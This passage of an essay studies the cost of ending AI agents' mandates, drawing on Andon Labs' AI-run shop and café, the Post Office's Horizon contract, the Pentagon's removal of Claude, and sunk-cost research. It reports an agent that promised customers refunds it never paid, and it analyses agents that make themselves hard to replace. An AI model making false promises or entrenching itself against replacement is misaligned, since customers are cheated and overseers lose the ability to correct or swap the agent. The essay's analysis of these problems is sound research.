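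A principal may not learn of an agent's promises to customers until long after the agent makes them. In a vending machine simulation described by the Associated Press, an earlier Andon Labs agent told customers it would issue refunds and never did. In a real business, the principal would still owe those refunds, and might learn of them only after the agent's mandate had ended.

A promise without an end date can outlast the mandate of the agent that made it. Suppose the repair shop's agent announces free lifetime adjustments for the first 500 customers. The announcement costs nothing to make and brings in customers during the mandate. If half of the 500 come back once a year for $40 worth of work, the promise costs the company $10,000 a year indefinitely. When the company closes the shop, it must either compensate these customers or break its word to all of them.

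A company can also lose credibility by reversing a statement that nobody could enforce. Experiments on how the public judges presidents offer some evidence. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a hypothetical president who threatened to use force in a foreign crisis and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the start. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that this disapproval is weaker if the president explains that new information changed the decision. Customers may not judge a company the way voters judge a president, but a principal that ends a project because circumstances changed would probably benefit from explaining what changed.

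Nobody bills a principal for lost credibility, so the principal can easily omit or exaggerate it when estimating what it would lose by exiting. Continuing a failing project can also damage a reputation, and a fair comparison includes both kinds of harm.

Sometimes an agent announces something that its principal does not believe. Less than two weeks after the shop opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought this unlikely, and the shop missed the target. Nobody appears to have relied on the forecast, so missing it did Andon Labs little harm. A company that had given lenders or suppliers the same forecast could have faced harder questions from them.

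### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the shop before Luna started work. Luna then received internet access, a company card, a budget of $100,000 and instructions to set up a profitable store, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI store manager fired its first human*. The founders helped with permits. Luna found contractors and painters, commissioned a muralist, set the prices and chose a stock of books, candles, prints and games. It hired two people before the shop opened in April, but forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and had to call an employee in at the last minute. Later that month, its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

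Luna reported making dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. It turned to the founders, whom it called the Board, when a tool broke or it was unsure about strategy. In one week it approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and changes to employees' schedules. Each of these commitments was small, and Andon Labs would have needed the records to know the total.

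Luna's first dismissal took months. An employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna responded with warnings and extra training. It had written an attendance policy but no longer had it in memory. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) adds that the employee had bought snacks with the company card after Luna withdrew its approval, and had left the shop unattended. Luna then hurried to fill the position and recommended a candidate who had missed the first scheduled interview.

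Luna had hired three employees by the time it dismissed one of them, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai*. The dismissal cost little under California law, so its cost cannot explain the months of delay. Co-founder Lukas Petersson told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

In September, a reporter from SFGate visited and found no other customers. According to the report, which Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes, the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of the tokens Luna used. More than two years of the lease remained. If the rent were $6,000 a month and 30 months were left, Andon Labs would still owe $180,000, three times the money in Luna's account. The $100,000 cap on Luna's spending did not limit the company's liability.

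The shop was still operating in late 2026. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published on December 2, shows an unexplained figure of $26,247.21 on the shop's checkout screen. If this is Luna's balance, it has fallen by another $34,000 since September. The screen also lists Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2; in August it was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs has thus replaced the model that hired the first employees and made the first deals with suppliers, but the company still has its obligations under the lease and to its staff.

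Ending Luna's mandate and closing the shop are therefore separate decisions. Andon Labs formally employs all the staff and guarantees their pay, so it could hand the shop to a human manager at any time without dismissing anyone. This arrangement makes the agent easier to replace but doesn't make the shop cheaper to close, since the company would still owe the rent and whatever it has guaranteed to the employees.

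### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also secured the lease for the café and provided the starting money. Mona obtained permits for food service and outdoor seating, advertised jobs on LinkedIn and Indeed, and hired baristas. It often messages them outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Sweden. Lichtenberg reported that the café nevertheless passed a Swedish labor inspection.

In June, a screen in the café showed that Mona had 18,486 kronor left of an initial 300,000 (about $28,000), according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The Associated Press had earlier reported that less than $5,000 remained of a starting budget of a little over $21,000, and that much of the spending had gone on one-time setup costs. If a barista earned 28,000 kronor a month, one month's notice for one barista would have cost more than Mona had left in June.

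Setup costs are sunk, so the café's daily results matter more for deciding whether to continue. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in, leaving nothing to cover coffee, wages or rent. The café can hardly have survived from June to November on 18,486 kronor, so Andon Labs has presumably added money.

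Mona's mistakes also burden people outside the company. It ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. When it notices an error, it often sends suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. A cancellation can waste a supplier's time even when the principal pays nothing for it. The police returned Mona's first application for outdoor seating, which included a sketch of a street Mona had never seen. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, objected that none of these people had agreed to take part in an experiment, and argued that a human should approve actions that affect outsiders.

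Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that the ordering problems probably come from Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Mona forgets old orders once they fall outside this window. Luna's lost attendance policy was a similar failure. A principal preparing for a renewal therefore needs a record of such an agent's commitments that does not depend on the model's memory.

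The café's website names a Swedish limited company, Vectorview AB, as its operator, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. This structure can cap exit costs. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors could normally claim only what it owned, unless its parent had guaranteed the debts. For this reason, landlords often ask for such a guarantee before they sign a lease.

### Why Andon Labs keeps going

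Commitments accumulated at both the shop and the café, but neither case shows a principal forced to renew an agent's mandate. Humans made the largest commitments. Andon Labs itself chose the three-year lease in San Francisco, so it is not an example of an agent narrowing its principal's choices. The electricity contract in Stockholm is a better example, but it is probably too small to force anyone to keep a café open.

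The company also has reasons to continue that are unrelated to sales. Its founders never expected the San Francisco shop to be lucrative. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026), co-founder Axel Backlund told ABC News that the goal was to understand how AI models behave in situations likely to become common. In Axios's *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), an employee said, "We're not pushing sales." Barmann regards the shop mainly as marketing for the start-up. Research data and publicity both belong in B, the benefit still to come, and a shop that uses up $40,000 in about five months may be a cheap way to get them.

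Andon Labs also does not appear to regret starting the shop. In September, after months of losses, it released a research preview of Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to AI agents, so that it could observe many more such experiments. An ordinary retailer with the same lease and sales would be a better test, because it would have little reason to stay except the cost of leaving.

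### Promises an agent cannot break

A company can usually get out of a contract by breaking it and paying compensation. This limits the cost of leaving, but it also means the other side cannot be sure of getting what it agreed to. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi want to give people who deal with AI agents firmer assurance, because compensation cannot undo every harm and the threat of a lawsuit may not deter an agent. Their system therefore prevents breaches instead of penalizing them.

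In a proof-carrying contract, the parties write their terms in a formal language that a computer can check. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls the agent's access to money, documents and tools. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the terms whatever happens next. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails, after which the agent can correct the proof or try something else. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the terms hold throughout, even if the agent is malicious, provided that the Airlock works as described and its models of the tools match reality.

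Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees, and may send the passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds a further 300 euros in escrow until the work is done. Once the agent proves that it has confirmed the bookings and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass first, the family gets the 300 euros back.

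Suppose the family decides on the fifth day not to travel. Under an ordinary contract, it could call the agency, cancel and argue about the bill. The terms in the example allow a refund only after a refusal or on the thirtieth day. Until then, the agent could keep booking hotels within the budget and collect its fee for a trip that nobody wants. The protection that stops a client from cheating the agency also prevents a client who has honestly changed its mind from cancelling. If an agent made many such contracts for its principal, leaving them would cost the principal more than under ordinary law, and the principal would have less room to negotiate that cost down.

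The same mechanism could also keep exit costs low. The family's limit applies to the agent's total commitments, so the agent cannot get around it by splitting a large purchase into small ones. A principal could set a similar limit on the total cost of stopping. With a limit of $100,000, the repair shop's agent could have taken the rolling lease and incurred the $70,000 in severance and refunds, but the Airlock would have rejected the long lease. This would work only if the system had a reliable figure for the cost of ending each commitment, which is harder to get than a price. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot repair an agreement with the wrong terms. They also develop their method for one agent under one contract, while a shop deals with many suppliers on different terms.

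Exit rights would be as binding as the other terms of such a contract. If the travel contract let the family cancel for 50 euros before the first booking, the agency could not delay the cancellation or charge more.

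## Dependencies and half-finished projects

A principal can depend on an agent even when it owes nobody anything. Suppose the bicycle company's lease has run out, its suppliers all work on rolling terms and it owes its mechanics no severance. The company can end the agent's mandate whenever it likes, but if only the agent knows how to run the booking system, the shop can't open on Monday without the agent.

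Replacing an agent and closing the business it runs are separate decisions, as they are at Luna's shop in San Francisco. Dependencies mostly make the agent harder to replace.

### How a shop comes to depend on its agent

The agent may build systems that only it understands. For example, it might write its own software for booking repairs and ordering parts because that is quicker than adapting a commercial package. Whoever takes over has to work out what the software does before changing it. That takes less effort than it would have a few years ago, because another AI agent could read the code in minutes. But the code might exempt one customer from paying deposits without recording who agreed to that or whether the deal still holds.

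The agent may also keep the only records of what each supplier promised. Without them, a successor has to ask the suppliers, who may remember the promises differently.

Mechanics also get used to messaging the agent when a job is done and having it write the invoice. Under a new agent or a human manager, they would have to learn another routine, and some invoices would go missing for a few weeks.

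Finally, the company may lose the people or skills it would need to take the work back. If it lets its bookkeeper go because the agent does the books, it saves a salary during the mandate but has to recruit someone if the mandate ends. If the bookkeeper stays but only approves the agent's entries, they may be out of practice after two years.

Suppose switching agents would cost the company $15,000: $8,000 to rebuild the software, $4,000 to reconstruct the records, and $3,000 for retraining and billing mistakes. A rival agent's work would be worth $1,000 a month more than the current agent's. Over a one-year mandate, the company would gain only $12,000 by switching, so it keeps the agent it has. Over two years it would gain $24,000 and end up $9,000 ahead. A company that looks only one year ahead will reject the switch at every renewal, even though it would have been better off switching at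 the first opportunity.

### Skills that fade

The best-known evidence that people lose skills when AI helps them comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark suspicious growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that doctors did without such software at four Polish centers, before and after the centers introduced it. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of such a decline. It notes that the Polish study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the drop.

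*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no decline in doctors' polyp detection after they stopped using AI software. The researchers followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. The doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 29.7% of examinations before and 30.0% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software. After its removal, their results did not differ significantly from their initial results, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

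The two studies used different measures and tested different situations. The Polish centers had made the software part of their routine, so their doctors may have come to expect its help, while the Norwegian doctors knew it was gone. But in both countries, doctors kept examining patients themselves. An employee whose job an agent has taken over completely gets much less practice, and neither study covered that situation.

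The evidence on programmers is mostly about skills they never acquire. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks in a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

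Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns. Average scores ran from 65% to 86% in the three patterns that involved asking for explanations or thinking the problem through, and from 24% to 39% in the three that left most of the thinking to the assistant. The highest average came from people who had the assistant write the code and then made sure they understood it, though each average covers only a handful of people.

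*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports something similar for logic puzzles. People who asked an AI for help did worse once it was no longer available, and they asked more often when help was easy to get. Since participants chose when to ask, some of the difference may come from existing differences between them rather than from using the AI.

No one knows how large these effects are in real organizations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' data on AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't record what anyone learned.

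### Code that its owners cannot explain

A principal's staff need to understand the particular things the agent has built, and general skills alone don't provide that. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of understanding in 54 computer science students, who each built a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Afterward, all the students answered 12 questions about their own code and then had 20 minutes to add new features with only the chatbot to help.

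The students who used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but understood their code much less well. They did slightly better at adding features, because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Most of them still preferred the agent.

The agent showed the students each change to accept or reject and summarized what it had done, yet the group as a whole still fell well behind in understanding. Students who accepted edits automatically understood the least. A manager who checks in every week to approve an agent's work may likewise be unable to take it over. Judging the results wouldn't reveal the problem, since novices using the agent handed in code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less.

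In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT regarded 44.6% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 80.8% for students who worked without AI. Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that when they used AI, they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do and had less control over its design. They reported no real change in finding and fixing bugs.

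A principal can find out how dependent it is on an agent by trying to do without it for an hour. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes a suitable exercise, in which experimenters cut off novices' access to AI without warning, broke a feature in each novice's program and gave them 30 minutes to repair it.

### Managers who make themselves hard to replace

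Economists have studied this kind of dependence in human managers. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, describe a secretary who files documents in a way nobody else can figure out, and a plant manager who is always in the middle of a new project that only they can complete. Their model concerns chief executives who make themselves hard to replace through the investments they choose.

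The manager first invests the company's money in something they can run better than any likely successor. A railroad expert, for example, upgrades the railroad. The board lets this happen because it can't judge the investment well, and the company can't get the money back by selling the assets. The manager and the board negotiate pay only after the money is spent. Because the cost is now sunk, the board sensibly ignores it and asks how much more the company will earn under this manager than under someone else. The manager can demand more pay when that difference is larger.

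Let a be the manager's ability, s the successor's, and G(I) what an investment of I earns per unit of ability. The gap is then

(a − s) × G(I)

Suppose a successor would earn three-quarters as much from a company's railroad as the current manager does. The amount the company would lose by replacing the manager then grows with every extra dollar it invests in the railroad, including dollars it would have done better to keep.

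| Invested | Earned under the manager | Earned under a successor | Gap | Profit under the manager |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $1.0 million |
| $2 million | $3.2 million | $2.4 million | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |
| $3 million | $4.0 million | $3.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |

The company would do best with an investment of $2 million. But if the manager can claim as pay half of the gap between what the company earns under the manager and what it would earn under a successor, investing a third million raises that pay from $400,000 to $500,000. A manager who owns 1% of the shares loses only $3,000 on them, so the manager invests $3 million. The board then rightly keeps the manager, because $4 million less $500,000 in pay is still more than the company would earn under a successor.

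An obedient AI agent in the manager's place would want no pay and care only about the company's profit, so it would stop investing at $2 million. The gap would still be $0.8 million, four-fifths of what the self-interested manager created. Only the last million of the manager's investment required a selfish motive. The agent's gap arises because it is better than its successor at running what it built, and because the company can't recover the investment. Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for the company.

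An obedient agent can still entrench itself too much by planning as if it will always be there. Suppose the repair shop's agent can build custom software that will be worth $100,000 if the agent stays and $60,000 if a successor takes over. A standard package would be worth $90,000 under anyone. Choosing the custom software therefore gains $10,000 if the agent stays but loses $30,000 if it is replaced. By the same rule as for the leases, the agent should choose the standard package if the chance that the company will replace the agent exceeds 25%.

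The company that sells the agent can also have a financial interest in making it hard to replace, even if the agent doesn't know it. If replacing the agent would cost the repair shop $15,000, the vendor could raise its renewal price by almost that much before the shop would switch to an otherwise equal rival.

Some of Shleifer and Vishny's model transfers poorly to AI. They argue that managers prefer unwritten understandings with employees and suppliers, because people trust the manager personally and may leave when the manager does. But an agent's principal can change the underlying AI model while keeping the agent's name and email address, as Andon Labs did with Luna, and suppliers might not notice.

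An agent's motives should also be easier to discover than a manager's. Shleifer and Vishny concede that they can hardly disprove the rival theory that managers simply invest in what they enjoy, since that theory fits whatever managers do. One could give two copies of an agent the same decision, tell only one that its mandate will end whatever it does, and compare what they build.

Shleifer and Vishny suggest that generous severance pay can make managers less eager to become irreplaceable, and that head offices can limit the damage by giving divisions fixed investment budgets. Severance would not influence an agent that never wanted to keep its post, but a fixed budget limits how much any agent can build, whatever its motives.

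### When dismissing a poor performer is irrational

A company can have reason to keep a manager who has performed badly even if an equally capable replacement is available. In Casamatta and Guembel's *Managerial Legacies and Entrenchment* (2004), a manager chooses a long-term strategy and then must work to carry it out over two periods. Talented managers choose good strategies and others choose bad ones, but at first nobody, including the manager, knows whether this manager is talented. If the first period goes badly, the company can hire someone new to carry out the same strategy.

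The replacement is just as good at the job but costs more to motivate. Suppose that after the bad first period there is a 50% chance that the strategy is good. Hard work raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points if the strategy is good and makes no difference if it isn't, so on average it adds 10 points. If working hard costs the manager the equivalent of $50,000, they will do it only if success is worth at least $500,000 to them.

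Success would show that the original manager's strategy was good after all and restore their reputation. If that is worth $300,000 in future earnings, a bonus of $200,000 is enough. The newcomer didn't choose the strategy, so success wouldn't be evidence of their talent, and the company has to offer them the full $500,000. It is therefore cheaper to keep the manager who failed. This makes a threat to dismiss poor performers time-inconsistent, like the threat to close the repair shop, and managers can see this in advance.

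This argument depends on managers' concern for their careers, and most of it fails for AI. An agent doesn't need a bonus to work hard, and a new agent doesn't ask for a bigger one when it inherits somebody else's strategy. Unless something else prevents it, a principal can credibly threaten to replace an agent that performs badly. The argument might still apply to vendors. A vendor whose agent has failed publicly may offer a discount to fix the problem, while a new vendor may refuse to guarantee results on a project it didn't plan.

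Casamatta and Guembel's explanation for golden handshakes also changes if the agent has no career to protect. In one version of their model, the manager sometimes learns that the strategy is bad, and the company has to pay the manager to reveal this because admitting failure damages the manager's reputation. An agent without a career at stake could report it without being paid.

The difficulty of judging a successor does carry over from chief executives to AI agents. A new chief executive can blame poor results on the previous one, and often does. If the repair shop gets a new agent in July and loses money until December, the company can't easily tell whether the new agent is bad or the old one left problems behind. At the next renewal, the company will know less about the new agent than it would have known about the old one, which is a small reason not to switch.

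### Nearly finished

Many projects are worth nothing until they are complete. A bridge that reaches three-quarters of the way across a river carries no traffic. As work proceeds, the remaining cost shrinks while the benefit of finishing stays the same, so the case for continuing gets stronger, as it did for Dewatripont and Maskin's bank.

Finishing is often the right decision. Suppose the repair shop's agent is moving all the company's records to a new database, which will be worth $100,000 once every record has been moved and nothing until then. The agent estimated that the move would cost $80,000. It has now spent that and needs another $30,000. The company wouldn't have started had it known the total would be $110,000, which is more than the database is worth. But it can now get something worth $100,000 for another $30,000, so it should finish.

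The trouble starts if the agent spends the $30,000 and again reports that it needs $30,000 more. Suppose that at the first overrun the company thought two explanations were equally likely. If the agent had hit a single unlucky snag, another $30,000 would have an 80% chance of finishing the job. If the old records were a mess, each further $30,000 would have only a 10% chance. The average chance was 45%, which gave the extra spending an expected value of $45,000 to the company, so renewing was right.

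When the job still isn't done, the probability that the mess is the explanation rises from 50% to 82%, and the chance that the next $30,000 will finish the job falls to 23%. The company would be paying $30,000 for something worth $23,000 on average, so it should stop. If it believes the estimate every time, each renewal seems to offer $100,000 for $30,000, and after four renewals the company will have spent $200,000 and still not have the database. People also feel drawn to finish what is almost done, but a company could make this mistake without that feeling, just by believing each estimate.

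To avoid it, the company can compare each estimate of the remaining cost with the previous one. If it has spent $30,000 and the estimate hasn't changed, newly discovered work has cancelled out all the progress. An estimate can also fall by more than the company has spent, as happened on one part of the Fermat proof, where weeks of expected work turned into a day.

An unfinished project also makes it harder to change agents. If the old agent could complete a half-built database for $30,000 and a new one would need $50,000 because it has to understand the work first, the company may keep an agent it dislikes until the project is done. By then the agent may be halfway through something else. If an agent starts an eight-month project every four months, at least one project will be unfinished at every renewal date. This can happen without the agent planning it, since starting the next job while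 the last one is winding down is an efficient way to work.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The UK Post Office has been trying for years to leave Horizon, the computer system that Fujitsu provides for its branches. It has a strong reason to leave, because it prosecuted hundreds of branch operators using Horizon's faulty figures.

The contract was due to expire in March 2023. In a 2021 notice, the Post Office extended it by a year, with an option for another, because changing contractors would cause "significant inconvenience and substantial duplication of costs". It held no competition, citing an "absence of competition for technical reasons".

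The Post Office tried to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centers to the cloud, but ran into technical problems it could not overcome at a reasonable cost. It went back to Fujitsu's data centers and extended those services for a year from April 2023 for £16.5 million. The Stack, a technology news site, reported a further £36 million extension to April 2025, which took total spending with Fujitsu above £2.3 billion.

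The replacement, called New Branch IT, then ran late. According to another Post Office notice, the delays made it impossible to switch before the contract expired on March 31, 2025. More extensions followed. The latest runs from April 2026 to March 2027 and costs £41 million before tax, as the Post Office confirmed in response to a freedom of information request. In a statement carried in Black Country Radio's *Post Office agrees fresh extension to scandal-hit Fujitsu Horizon deal*, the Post Office said it was committed to leaving Fujitsu and Horizon as soon as possible.

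The Post Office was free to leave Fujitsu without penalty when its contract ended. But without Horizon or a substitute, its branches couldn't have served customers, and a year of that would have cost far more than £41 million. Each extension was probably the best choice at the time. The expensive mistakes came earlier, when the Post Office failed to get a replacement ready in time.

The system's design made it harder to replace. Horizon combines five systems in one, covering financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail, and the Post Office says its inflexible structure makes changes difficult. The replacement was also half-finished, so Horizon's renewals depended on how late that project was running.

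The Post Office has since planned to have a different supplier run Horizon while it develops a new system, and it expected to award that contract by July 2026. On June 30, Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reported a third delay to the contract for the new branch system. In August, the American software company OneView Commerce (2026) announced that it had won the contract for the new system.

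### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US Defense Department has recently had to replace an AI model deeply embedded in its work. Anthropic's Claude was the first model approved for classified military networks, and until early 2026 the only one. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In early March, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and set a six-month deadline for removing its products. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, told Fortune (2026) that its leaders had only recently realized how dependent they were on a single software provider.

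Changing the model itself was easier than replacing what people had built on it. A source close to Palantir, a defense software company, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". But Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting platform, contained prompts and workflows that developers had made with Anthropic's coding tool, according to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026). Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Staff would lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data, and some had gone back to doing such work by hand in Excel. The head of one contractor said that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

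Some staff delayed the removal on purpose. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. This was a reasonable way to keep an option open, since a quick removal would have been wasted effort if they had settled, but it meant that the people responsible for the removal were working against it.

The department still removed Anthropic's products much faster than the certification estimate suggested. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that Michael told journalists about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by September 10, and that Maven had moved months earlier. In early October the department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono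 deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Claude had still been in active use the week before, according to BBC sources cited by the Russian-language site hronika.info in *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026). The removal took about seven months and missed its deadline by about a month.

As with the British aircraft carriers, many of the warnings about leaving came from people with a reason to stay. In this case they were users who liked Claude and contractors who would have to do the rebuilding. They may have been right about the cost, though not about the time. The department hasn't published what the move cost, so we can't check. An ordinary company couldn't have ordered its suppliers to hurry the way the department did.

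Military staff found Claude useful and built their work around it while no other model had clearance. Nothing in these reports suggests that Claude or Anthropic set out to make the department dependent. Michael said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, since another company might have overtaken Anthropic. The department now uses models from several companies, so the next time it removes one, it should have alternatives that already have clearance.

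## Escalation of commitment in people and organizations

A principal may also renew failing work when stopping would cost it almost nothing. For example, a homeowner may finish a kitchen to avoid wasting the $20,000 already spent, even though they could cancel without a fee. If principals often decide this way, making it cheaper to stop won't be enough to end bad mandates. Researchers have studied this well-known tendency, called escalation of commitment, since the 1970s, but the evidence for it is mixed.

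### A choice between two divisions

Barry Staw set the pattern for this research in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play the financial vice-president of a struggling manufacturer. Half first read ten years of sales and earnings figures and then had to put $10 million of research money into one of the company's two divisions. Five years later in the story, some learned that the division they had picked was recovering while the other sank further, and the rest learned the opposite. They could then divide another $20 million between the two as they liked. The other half made only this second decision, after reading that an earlier executive had made the first.

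| Average amount given to the division chosen first | It had done badly | It had done well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The student had chosen it | $13.0 million | $9.2 million |
| Someone else had chosen it | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

In an experiment by Staw, students gave a losing division over $3 million more if they had chosen it themselves. Staw attributed this to self-justification, since cutting the division off would have meant admitting a mistake, while more money might still prove the choice right.

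The experiment doesn't show that these students decided badly. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek point out in *Escalation Bias* (1993) that nobody could tell from the figures which division would make better use of the money, so a sensible person could have backed either. When the division chosen first had done well, the other division was the one in trouble, and it still received more than half of the $20 million. Many students apparently thought that a division in trouble needed the money more, whoever had chosen it.

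Several attempts to reproduce Staw's result have failed. Armstrong and colleagues used Staw's case materials but replaced the research budget with one for advertising or product design. Staw's students had put 65% of the money into their own first choice after bad news and 46% after good news. Across seven comparisons with 365 students, Armstrong and colleagues found 54% after bad news and 55% after good news. They also mention a replication by Singer and Singer, whose 96 participants put only 46% into the failing project they had chosen.

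Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) translated Staw's scenario into Polish and tested another 365 people. Participants gave somewhat more to projects that had done well, and who had made the first decision made no difference. Unlike Staw, they didn't ask people to justify their first choice in writing, and this omission might have weakened the feeling of responsibility. But Armstrong and colleagues did ask for a written justification and also found no escalation.

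Other results are more favorable to Staw. Białek and colleagues list a successful replication with simulated management decisions, and another experiment in which German participants escalated but Chinese participants did not. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. Personal responsibility may therefore matter in some settings, but a principal can't assume it will matter as much as it did in Staw's 1976 experiment. The task is still in use, and Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave it to a language model in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*.

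### Planes, ski trips and theater tickets

Staw varied who was responsible for an investment, while Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, varied whether any investment had been made. They ran ten experiments, nearly all questionnaires for college students. In the best known, students imagined running a company that had budgeted $10 million for a plane that radar couldn't detect. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and far more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would still spend the last 10% of the money. Other students read that the company had spent nothing and that an employee proposed putting $1 million into such a plane. Only 10 of 60 agreed. In case students thought a $1 million plane would be shoddy, Arkes and Blumer raised the proposed budget to $10 million for another group, and again 10 of 60 agreed.

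Only the first group could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million. Even someone who ignored past spending might find that attractive. In 1993, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied how much a company had spent on a project independently of how close it was to finishing. People's willingness to continue depended on how close the project was to completion and hardly at all on the money already spent. People's choices about the radar plane may therefore have had more to do with the project being nearly finished than with sunk costs.

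In another of Arkes and Blumer's questionnaires, students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, then found that both were on the same weekend. Although they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, 33 of 61 chose Michigan. When other students imagined that a radio station was offering them one of the two trips for free, 44 of 86 still chose Michigan, the trip worth $100. Arkes and Blumer treated this as an inconclusive test of whether people care more about their own money. It also raises a more basic doubt about whether the first group chose Michigan because they had spent more on it. A price can influence people who have spent nothing, perhaps because they assume that the more expensive trip is better.

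In an experiment with real money, Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned the first 60 people to buy a season ticket at a university theater to pay $15 (the full price), $13 or $8. They left out six who were attending as couples and counted the tickets that the others used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. Because prices were assigned at random, the groups should have been equally fond of theater. However, the difference was only just statistically significant, and each group had fewer than 20 people. Over the last five plays, there was no clear difference. If the influence of past spending fades within months, it may be weaker at an annual renewal than at a monthly check-in.

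The cleanest evidence comes from *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020). Participants worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for one that was clearly better, yet 23% kept the first. People tend to value things more once they own them, and Ronayne and colleagues estimate that this explains about a third of the effect. That leaves roughly 15% of participants who may have kept their lottery because of the work they had put in.

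Other experiments have found no sunk-cost effect, or the reverse of one. Białek and colleagues describe an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people honored sunk costs in hypothetical stories but did the opposite when they made actual choices. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) report that repeated attempts to confirm an earlier finding about mental effort failed, and that researchers now disagree about whether such effort creates a sunk-cost effect.

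### Why people persist

Arkes and Blumer think people mainly want to avoid looking wasteful. They asked students to imagine having two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and having to throw one away. Most had no preference, but 21 chose to eat the $5 dinner and only two chose the $3 one. In another story, a printing company could buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. When the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students said they would buy the press. When it had just spent the money on a press of its own, only 43 of 81 said they would, although the competitor's press offered the same proportional improvement. A principal might likewise refuse a better booking system because its agent has just finished building one.

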